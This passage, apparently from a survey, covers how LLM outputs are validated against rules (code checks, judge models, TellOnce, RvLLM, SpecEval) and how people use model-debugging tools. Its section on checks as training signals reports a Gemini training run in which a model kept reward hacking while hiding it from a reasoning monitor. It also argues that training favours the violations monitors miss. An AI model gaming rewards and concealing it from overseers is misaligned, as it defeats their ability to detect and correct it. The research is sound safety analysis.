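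Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives an example of a rule from clinical research. An assistant whose job is to answer questions about a research platform's settings shouldn't recommend treatments, even correct ones. Zhou also notes that the same input can produce different outputs, so one good answer is weak evidence that the model follows a rule. If a model breaks a rule in 5% of its answers to a question, ten answers in a row will all follow the rule about 60% of the time.

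Agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using other software, and they leave long records of their actions. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 32 transcripts from coding agents, each about a million tokens long, the length of several novels. An agent can produce the right result and still break a rule on the way, for example by deleting a file it should have kept, so a checker has to examine its actions as well as its final answer.

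### Rules for code and rules for a judge

Code can check any rule about the exact characters of an output, such as its length, its format, or strings it must or must not contain. The lender might start with this function:

```python
def check_letter(letter):
    return {
        "at most 150 words": len(letter.split()) <= 150,
        "has a reference number": "Ref:" in letter,
        "promises nothing": "guarantee" not in letter.lower(),
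    }
```

The first two checks are reliable, but the third rejects the harmless sentence "We cannot guarantee a decision by Friday" and accepts "You are certain to get the loan next year". A judge model, a language model that checks whether an output meets a written criterion, can usually tell these sentences apart, but it costs more to run than a line of code and also makes mistakes.

Sometimes a developer can reword a rule so that code can check it. In an example from *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), a developer first tells a model to write a "concise" film recommendation and later changes this to a limit of 100 words. Code can easily check the limit, but a 90-word recommendation can still contain unnecessary words.

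Both kinds of check can run on every output without a label, like Kang and colleagues' model assertions.

### Turning a correction into a check

People often state their rules for agents by complaining. TellOnce, a system by Zhou and colleagues, turns such corrections into rules for later tasks without retraining the agent. When a user corrects the agent, a separate program infers what the user wants, where the rule applies and any exceptions. The program doesn't store instructions that only concern the current task. It also compares the new rule with existing ones, so a later correction can replace an earlier one.

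TellOnce then gives each rule one of four outcomes. The table shows how it might treat four corrections, the first two of which Zhou and colleagues quote:

| Outcome | When it applies | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Check in code | The rule is simple, has no exceptions and applies everywhere | "Clean temporary files before finishing" |
| Check by a judge model | Someone has to interpret the output | "Explain the important tradeoffs when recommending an option" |
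| Guidance only | The rule is clear, but TellOnce can't produce a reliable check | "Think about the design before you write code" |
| Inactive | The meaning is unclear | "Do it more like the other one" |

The agent sees rules with the first three outcomes as written guidance. It never sees inactive rules.

TellOnce tests each check before using it. A language model writes examples that obey the rule, examples that break it and examples to which it doesn't apply. A second call to a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended labels, and decides whether the check preserves the meaning of the rule. TellOnce activates the check only if the two sets of labels agree and the check gives the right result on every example. Otherwise it can revise the check up to three times. This procedure would probably reject the lender's search for "guarantee" if one of the examples contained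 "cannot guarantee". But language models write and label all the examples, so a faulty check could still pass if they misinterpret the rule in the same way.

During a task, each TellOnce check returns "satisfied", "violated", "not applicable" or "unknown". "Unknown" matters for agents because the record may not contain the evidence a check needs, and TellOnce doesn't count missing evidence as compliance. If a check finds a violation, TellOnce can block the action or prompt the agent to revise its work. It limits the number of revisions and records any violation that remains.

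Zhou and colleagues first tested whether checks help, using 19 coding tasks with 29 preferences, all from one user's history. Without any reminder, six models satisfied 31.6% of the preferences on average. They satisfied 55.0% with the full list of rules in the prompt, and about the same share (54.0%) with only the relevant rules. When the relevant rules came with explicit criteria and checks, the models satisfied 70.1%.

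In a larger experiment, simulated users corrected agents during a set of practice tasks, and the agents then worked on new tasks without further corrections. One benchmark, ClawArena, tests agents on information that changes over time. From the other, MemoryArena, Zhou and colleagues used travel-planning tasks. The table shows the share of answers that broke at least one preference:

| Benchmark | Model | No memory | Relevant rules as text | Rules with checks |
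|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

In travel planning, nearly all of the reduction in violations came from the written rules. On ClawArena, the checks prevented about 15 more violations per 100 answers, but more than a third of the answers still broke a preference. The agents did their tasks about as well with TellOnce as without it. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three simulated users, and the ClawArena results varied a lot between them.

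### The arithmetic of a judge model

Suppose a judge model reads 10,000 of the lender's letters, of which 1% break a rule. It has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the letters that break the rule. Its specificity, the share of acceptable letters that it passes, is 95%. The number of flags is then:

- 100 bad letters × 0.90 = 90 correct flags
- 9,900 acceptable letters × 0.05 = 495 false alarms

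The judge raises 585 flags, of which only 90, or 15%, are right. It also misses ten bad letters.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on the specificity and on how common violations are. With the sensitivity still at 90%, the results are:

| Letters that break the rule | Specificity | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 189 | 90 | 48% |
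| 1% | 99.9% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 95% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |

The judge in the first row can still be useful. A person who reviews the 585 letters it flags will find 90 of the 100 bad ones without having to read the other 9,415. But if the lender blocks flagged letters automatically, it will stop 495 acceptable ones.

The lender would make a different mistake if it reported that 5.85% of its letters break the rule, nearly six times the true figure. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

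true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, which is correct. However, the lender needs to know the specificity very precisely. If it were 94.15% instead of 95%, the judge would raise 585 flags even if every letter were acceptable. To measure a specificity of 95% to within half a percentage point, someone would have to read about 7,300 acceptable letters.

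A second judge with the same error rates could re-read the flagged letters. If the two judges made their mistakes independently, 106 flags would remain, and 77% of them would be correct. But two language models may misread the same sentence for the same reason, which would reduce the benefit.

### Rules written by experts in RvLLM

Measured error rates can be much higher than in this example. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 language models could detect violations of Singapore's railway regulations in 304 short scenarios. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest sensitivity, 78.3%, and GPT-4.1 nano the lowest, 11.8%. Specificity ranged from 87% to 100%, but only 24 scenarios contained no violation, so even a model that got all of these right could have a true specificity of about 88%.

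Stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best judges of late 2026 perform. They still show how much judges can differ on the same rules. A lender would therefore have to test its own judge on its own letters.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to take part of the decision away from the language model. Their system, RvLLM, lets an expert in a field write rules in a small language called ESL. The expert first describes some properties in plain words and then connects them with if-then statements. One regulation forbids chewing gum on railway premises:

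- InRailway(x): a person x is on some part of the railway premises
- ChewGum(x): a person x consumes or tries to consume chewing gum or bubble gum
- InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

In one scenario, Alex is chewing gum on a crowded train when a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. A language model reads the story and fills in the properties for each person. Both are on the railway and Alex is chewing gum, but whether the stranger is chewing gum is unknown. An ordinary program then applies the rule and concludes that Alex should not be chewing gum. This contradicts the story, so the program reports a violation for Alex but nothing for the stranger.

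This program makes no errors of logic, but it depends on the language model having read the story correctly. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for reading the scenario and for the original judgement, and counted a violation if either the model alone or RvLLM detected one:

| Model | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with RvLLM | Specificity alone | Specificity with RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
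| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |

Counting either alarm can only raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Asking the same model twice would have a similar effect, so some of the improvement may come from the second check rather than the logic. The extra false alarms matter more when violations are rare. In a batch of 10,000 scenarios with 100 violations, DeepSeek-V3 would find 16 more violations with RvLLM but raise about 435 more false alarms.

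A research scientist took three days to encode 31 of the 53 regulations as rules. ESL is meant for experts with little programming experience, but this experiment doesn't show how well a railway lawyer could write rules in it.

RvLLM can also query a model about the consequences of its own answer. If a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, a rule about multiplication implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM then queries the model about this second comparison, and a "no" would contradict the first answer. In tests with 100 such comparisons per model, RvLLM caught nearly all the wrong answers, but it also flagged some correct ones, including seven of the ten answers it flagged for Qwen 2.5 14B. The smallest Qwen model failed at the reading step every time, so RvLLM could not check its answers.

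The choice of reader made a large difference in a third test, on school problems about inequalities. RvLLM detected 12 of the 23 wrong solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B when DeepSeek-V3 was the reader, and five when Qwen 2.5 32B was. The three rules in this test covered only three types of mistake, so RvLLM would have missed some wrong solutions whichever model was the reader.

### Auditing models against their makers' rules

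Some AI companies publish documents that state how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses three of these documents as sets of validation rules. Its program splits each document into statements, such as OpenAI's instruction that its models should be rationally optimistic. GPT-4.1 then writes situations that test each statement, for example a message from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The model under test responds, and a judge model uses the statement and examples of good and bad answers to decide whether the response complies.

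Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six companies. Their main measure is how often a company's model follows the company's rules according to a judge from the same company:

| Company | Rules | Statements | Test prompts | Answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution | 49 | 980 | 82% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 76% |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022 | 23 | 460 | 64% |

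A model might judge its own answers leniently, but average scores from the three companies' judges were similar. The table is still a poor ranking of the companies, because each had to follow different rules and Google's were written for an older chatbot. It also doesn't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. For each statement, Ahmed and colleagues chose 20 prompts that had drawn a range of compliant and non-compliant answers, so difficult cases are probably more common in the test than in everyday conversations. The companies have since replaced the models.

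Some statements were easy to judge, such as the one in OpenAI's document that refusals should be about one sentence long, without preaching. GPT-4.1 did well on this, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote longer refusals. Code could check the length part of this rule by counting sentences.

A rule about imminent harm caused more trouble. It requires the model to try to prevent harm in dangerous situations, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that judges had marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. They concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording rather than its purpose. Averaging the scores of three judges had not solved the problem.

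A low score can therefore mean that the model behaved badly, that the judge made a mistake or that the rule is badly written. Someone has to read the answers to find out which. The lender could use the same method with its own guidelines for letters, and someone would likewise have to read the letters to explain a low score.

### Criteria that change during grading

Two projects from 2024 tried to help developers work out which rules they needed. SPADE looks for rules in the edit history of a prompt, the instructions a developer gives a language model. If the developer adds "Don't reference race in your answer", this suggests that an earlier answer mentioned race and that a check would be useful. Shankar and colleagues studied 19 prompts by users of LangChain, which provides software for language-model applications. About 65% of the kinds of edit they identified concerned content, and the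 rest concerned structure, such as the output format.

A few edits can produce more than 50 possible checks, many of them redundant. SPADE therefore uses a small set of labelled outputs to choose checks that together catch the bad outputs and rarely flag good ones. On nine applications with about 75 examples each, it needed 14% fewer checks than simpler methods and had a 21% lower rate of false alarms. SPADE doesn't automatically discard checks that never fired on the examples. The lender may still need a word limit, for instance, even if every sample letter is short.

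EvalGen also asks users to grade outputs. In Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a user works through these steps:

1. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each one, the user chooses between code and a judge model.
2. EvalGen writes several versions of each check. While it does so, the user marks some outputs as good or bad.
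3. EvalGen keeps the versions that agree best with the user's grades.
4. A report card shows the agreement, with a confusion matrix for each criterion.

Here the confusion matrix evaluates the check itself, with the user's grades as the labels and the check's verdicts as the outputs. A few grades are weak evidence of how accurate the check is. If a user has marked only two outputs as bad, a check that detects half of all bad outputs will catch both of them a quarter of the time and appear perfect. A user who marks an output as bad also doesn't say which criterion it failed.

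Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a task adapted from a real application. They generally liked it, but kept revising their criteria as they graded, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of those criteria only when they see the outputs. A study of nine people and one task can't show how common this is. If it is common, a team can't finish its list of rules before seeing the model's outputs, and a judge that once matched the team's grades may stop matching them as the criteria change.

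TellOnce suits this way of working better because it collects rules while people use an agent and can revise them after later corrections. But Zhou and colleagues tested such revisions mainly in controlled trials of individual components, so it is unclear how well the system would adapt to a user whose preferences keep changing.

### Viewers for answers and transcripts

Visual tools for language models mostly help people read outputs and judges' verdicts. Google's LLM Comparator, presented in 2024, shows two models' answers to the same prompts side by side. It also shows which answer a judge preferred and groups the judge's reasons into themes, so a developer can see, for example, that one model is preferred mainly because its answers are more detailed. Users can add their own rules as search patterns or short JavaScript functions, such as one that detects bulleted lists, and compare how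 often each model's answers match. The comparison has no pass mark, so the lender could see that one model writes longer letters but would have to check the 150-word limit elsewhere.

Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, searches agents' transcripts. The user describes a behaviour in words, such as "the agent cheats on the task", and a language model finds and links to the relevant passages. Docent therefore accepts almost any rule that can be put into words, even from people who don't program. Because a language model judges the transcripts, false alarms can add up over many of them, but the links make each flag quicker to verify.

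The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a Python framework for testing language models and agents. Its log viewer shows the messages, tool calls and score for each test case. Developers can write their rules as scoring functions or use ready-made scorers, some of which match text while others use a judge model to apply the developer's instructions. The viewer can filter and sort cases by score, but adding a new rule requires changing the code.

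A developer who doesn't need a display can write both kinds of rule in a plain file. Shankar and colleagues mention the prompt-testing tool promptfoo, which accepts criteria such as "The response is not apologetic" and passes them to a judge. They found in 2024 that such tools gave users little help in measuring the judge's accuracy. At best, users looked through its verdicts by hand.

### Checks as training signals

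A developer may want to train a model on an automatic check, rewarding answers that pass and penalising those that fail. Mistakes in the check then affect the model's behaviour as well as its score. For instance, a model trained with the judges from SpecEval's CPR example could learn to withhold instructions in an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake because companies increasingly use natural-language rules as training rewards.

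Google reported a case in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The shortcuts in question, known as reward hacks, earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these figures for the run:

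- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. So the model seems to have become much less explicit about hacking without giving up much of it. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating grew.

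In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Both the scale and the setting limit the result, since Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. But the mechanism doesn't depend on scale. Suppose a violation earns a model g extra points, the penalty is c points and the check detects the violation with probability p. On average, breaking the rule pays whenever

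g > p × c

A check's average sensitivity can be misleading, because the model learns to commit the violations the check detects least often. Suppose a violation earns 1 point but incurs a 5-point penalty if detected. If the check has 90% sensitivity, a violation loses 3.5 points on average. But if the model finds a variant that the check detects only 10% of the time, that variant earns half a point on average, and training will reinforce it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that more training can therefore make a model better at evading its monitor and so less safe.

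Asking for revisions, as TellOnce does, carries a milder version of this risk. If an agent keeps breaking a rule and the judge misses 10% of violations, at least one of three attempts will get past the judge 27% of the time, assuming the judge's errors are independent. But the agent's weights don't change, so it doesn't learn from the violations the judge misses.

A developer who trains on a check needs another way to find violations that isn't part of the reward. This could be a second check on different evidence, such as the finished solutions instead of the reasoning, or a person who reads a random sample of outputs, including those that passed. Tools for inspecting a model's internals, such as attribution graphs, might also help, as long as the developer doesn't train on their results too.

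## Do these tools help people find real faults?

Many of the tools described so far rely on a person to notice that something is wrong, so their value depends on how people use them. Some researchers ask whether users like a tool, others test whether users can find faults in a model with it, and a few check whether the model improves after someone acts on a finding. A tool can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Users may like a chart but misread it, and a developer who collects data to fix a weakness that doesn't exist can make the model worse on other inputs.

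### What users think of the tools

Researchers can easily collect praise for these tools. *Gamut* (2019) presents an interactive tool for understanding models and reports that participants asked to use it in their own work. They evidently found it useful, but asking for it doesn't show that they had understood the model correctly.

In *VIME*, Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues (2024) let users choose between their own tool, VIME, and an extended version of the What-If Tool. VIME is for models that make a series of predictions, such as a car's speed at four points of an intersection. It draws the sequences as bands that flow from one step to the next. To the What-If Tool, they had added predictions and feature contributions for each step.

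The 14 participants, described in the paper as machine-learning experts, were all graduate students. Six examined a model of aggressive driving, and eight examined one that forecasts the physical functioning of people with multiple sclerosis. Each participant recreated the same scenario in both tools, then picked one for exploring scenarios of their own. Twelve picked VIME, and one of the other two later asked to switch to it. If participants had been equally likely to pick either tool, the chance of 12 or more picking VIME would be less than 1%.

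The preference is therefore probably real, but the What-If Tool was at a disadvantage because its main chart relates only two features at a time, which makes long sequences hard to follow. The What-If Tool was better than VIME for picking out a single sequence.

Participants did find faults. One noticed that cars in the driving model slowed from over 50 miles per hour to a complete stop within an intersection, which never happened in the data. But Das Antar and colleagues didn't count the faults people found with each tool, so the study measures preference much better than it measures debugging. They saw no notable difference in how quickly participants worked, but every task had a fixed length, so a difference was unlikely to appear.

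The evidence on fairness toolkits is mostly about what users need. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues recruited 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Each built a model to predict which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to use it on their model while thinking aloud. Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 other practitioners.

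Participants wanted to get started quickly, fit the toolkit into their existing code and learn about fairness while using it. They also wanted help explaining the results to non-technical colleagues. Some misused the toolkits, which Deng and colleagues attribute largely to how little time organisations allow for fairness work. Nobody did the same task without a toolkit, so the study can't show whether the toolkits helped people find unfairness they would otherwise have missed.

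### Planted bugs in a bird classifier

Researchers need to know which faults a model has to count how many of them people find. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, therefore planted faults in a classifier for ten bird species. In the training photographs, every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and no other bird did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. Some faults caused visible errors, while others led to right answers for the wrong reason, as when the model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them.

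The 18 participants all had experience with machine learning, though six had built an image model at most once. Each spent an hour with a design probe, a prototype for studying how people would use such a tool. It linked a confusion matrix to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction, and to text summaries of the features the model relied on. Participants scored one point for each bug they identified with a suitable fix and half a point for each bug without one. The average score was 3.5, and experienced participants found up to seven bugs. Balayn and colleagues conclude that two-thirds of the participants successfully identified bugs.

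It's hard to say how much of this success is due to the prototype, because nobody debugged the same model without it. The researchers also helped participants by discussing four particular failures with them after they had explored freely, and participants generally didn't think to look for correct answers reached for the wrong reasons until someone prompted them. The planted bugs also suited the prototype, since most concerned image features, which it displays.

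Three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs. Balayn and colleagues left them out of the results charts because their approach to debugging didn't match the prototype's. Some participants without experience of image models found one bug or none, because they didn't know where to start. A short explanation of how others had used the displays helped those who were stuck.

### Faults that people overlook or misread

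Some of these participants drew wrong conclusions from the displays. They assumed that whatever a saliency map highlighted in a correctly classified picture was a good feature to use, so they blamed other features for the errors. Others settled on an explanation after a few pictures and never checked it. Only two of the 18 asked how the tool computed the saliency maps.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied such mistakes with two widely used tools. They planted faults in US census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six of their 11 data scientists examined a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature:

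score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(working hours) + …

A user can look at each curve separately. The other five data scientists used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each of a more complex model's predictions among the features. The table shows how many of the 11 noticed each fault:

| Planted fault | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, in place of the real age for 10% of high earners | 4 |
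| Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Two columns with the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |

In total, participants made 11 of 44 possible discoveries, or 25%, although the researchers asked directly about the affected feature each time. The fault in the ages made the predictions spike at exactly 38. The duplicate column is easier to miss. If education should add 0.8 to someone's score, the model may add 0.4 for each column, so each one looks half as important as education is. Participants did much better on a question they could answer without a chart. Ten of the 11 recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

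Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. They also tended to favour deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious about it, even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do this.

RuleMatrix's users answered nearly all questions about its display correctly, but reading a chart is easier than recognising that what it shows is wrong, and people can miss a fault even when a chart displays it clearly. Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group working without a tool, so the charts in their study may still have helped.

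### A comparison with random errors

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison and checked whether the participants' conclusions were true. They tested Domino and PlaneSpot, two methods that search for groups of images on which a model fails. The model they used detects objects such as giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs, and they did not plant any faults in it.

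Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of pictures in which the model had missed the object. Participants didn't know which method had produced a group. For each group, they described where they thought the model failed, for example with broccoli on pizza.

Johnson and colleagues then collected pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy on its pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than accuracy on that type of object in general. They found enough matching pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

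| Source of the pictures | Pictures that fit the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino's advantage over random errors is unlikely to be due to chance, which is good evidence that at least one such tool helps people find real weaknesses. PlaneSpot's advantage could be due to chance. Still, a team that acted on every description would waste its effort about a quarter of the time with Domino and about half the time with PlaneSpot.

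The study also shows that users' impressions can be misleading. Participants found PlaneSpot's groups about as easy to describe as Domino's, and their descriptions fitted almost the same number of pictures, but fewer of the PlaneSpot descriptions were correct. Across both methods, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. This is probably because the methods look for errors, so they can pick out just the failures from a group that the model mostly handles well, as with the zebras photographed with people.

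Three people saw each group of pictures. All three described the same weakness for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A team could therefore benefit from having several people look at each group and testing all their ideas.

The CheckList experiment also had a comparison group, but its participants rated their own findings, whereas Johnson and colleagues tested their participants' claims on other pictures.

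### Does the model improve?

Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study suggested plausible repairs. Male pine grosbeaks are red and females are yellow, and the model often mistook the females for American goldfinches, so some participants proposed a separate class for each sex. Nobody retrained the model to see whether this would help. Most of the papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's survey also don't report whether suggested repairs improved the model.

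Newer studies of language-model agents face the same problem. *DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool that summarises the behaviour of several cooperating agents at different levels of detail. In its user study, participants identified failures, cited evidence and proposed fixes, but had no time to change the system. The researchers also had no set of correct diagnoses to check the participants' answers against, since diagnoses depend partly on a person's experience and opinions.

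*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets users return to an earlier point in a run and edit a message between agents. Users can quickly try a repair on one task this way, but an edit that fixes one run may not help the next.

A tool can also repair the faults that users identify. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) covers models that detect recognisable concepts in a picture and base their prediction on them. In six sessions, computer-science students marked the concepts they considered irrelevant, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. The method then removes the marked concepts and retrains the model, so researchers can measure the effect of a user's judgement directly by comparing the model's accuracy before and after.

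Even when accuracy rises, it can be unclear whether the repair is complete. In *Who's the Leader?* (2025), novices spent an hour debugging a machine-learning script with help from ChatGPT. The script had two faults in its code and one that came from the distribution of the data. The paper points out that people usually don't know the best performance a model could reach on a dataset. So if a novice fixes one fault and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the novice can't tell from the accuracy alone that two faults remain.

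The cause of an improvement can be uncertain too. RuleMatrix's developers saw accuracy rise after they added training records from a group on which their network did badly. But more data often helps whichever group it comes from, so a fair test would compare this repair with adding the same number of randomly chosen records. The developers were also using their own tool, so their result is weak evidence of how well other people would do with it.

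### The faults practitioners meet at work

These tools can't help people who have never heard of them. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations for *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), asking how each would decide whether a model that recognises rooms for blind people was ready for use. Most did not know the research literature on debugging models, and TensorBoard was the only tool from it that anyone mentioned. Many did use saliency maps.

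Balayn and colleagues blame a lack of awareness more than the quality of the tools, but that may be only part of the reason. When they showed experienced participants an unfamiliar type of explanation, only half could think of a use for it. Participants in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) stressed that difficult debugging depends heavily on intuition and experience, which a new tool doesn't supply.

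The 18 practitioners also skipped steps. The model had learned from photographs found on the web, but its users would take pictures in their own homes. Only two participants worried about such differences, and only three said they would test an explanation before acting on it. One of them, who suspected that the model associated white with kitchens, would cover everything else in a picture and see whether the score for "kitchen" rose. The others would mostly change the data or the model and check whether the results improved. The project was imaginary, so people may be more or less careful in their own work.

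Research on debugging also neglects many of the faults that practitioners report. Nguyen and colleagues matched 96 papers on debugging techniques to a catalogue of faults that other researchers had compiled from GitHub and interviews with developers. None of the techniques addressed the types of fault behind 52.6% of the GitHub issues or 70.3% of the problems mentioned in interviews. The papers mostly dealt with model design, training settings and the quality of training data. They neglected input in the wrong format, misuse of graphics processors and references to saved models that no longer exist.

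We can learn little about visual debuggers from these percentages, because Nguyen and colleagues searched 14 conferences and journals in software engineering and AI but none in visualisation or human-computer interaction, where many visual tools appear. Some of the neglected faults also stop the program with an error message, so people can find them without a special tool. Data-processing faults are more worrying, because they came up often in practice and the 96 papers rarely dealt with them. Both production bugs found with the What-If Tool were of this kind. Visual tools may therefore help where other debugging techniques are scarce, but two cases chosen by the tool's developers are weak evidence.

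### Is a timed task a fair test of exploration?

Designers of visual tools have a reasonable defence against some of these criticisms. A timed task needs a fault researchers already know about, while people explore a model to find faults nobody has thought of. The engineer who discovered swapped measurements with the What-If Tool started from predictions that looked odd, and no researcher could have set that task without already knowing about the bug. Speed is also a poor measure of exploration, since a user who takes longer may have noticed more. Kaur and colleagues add that a study has to be realistic without taking over an hour, which leaves little time to learn a complicated tool.

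Das Antar and colleagues accept that counting errors and measuring times could have shown how large VIME's benefit was, but argue that recording what people said and did still revealed where each tool helped or hindered them. This can be more useful than a score to someone improving a design.

The defence justifies not timing users, but researchers still need to check what users find. Johnson and colleagues let people describe any weakness they saw and tested the descriptions afterwards, without planting a fault or timing anyone. Researchers could evaluate VIME the same way, by collecting each participant's claims about the driving model and checking them against new recordings of real drivers.

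Studies of these tools need a comparison group, because people also find faults without them. In Johnson and colleagues' study, 35% of the descriptions that participants based on random errors were correct. If the researchers had tested only Domino, they might have credited it with correct descriptions that its users could have reached by looking at random errors.
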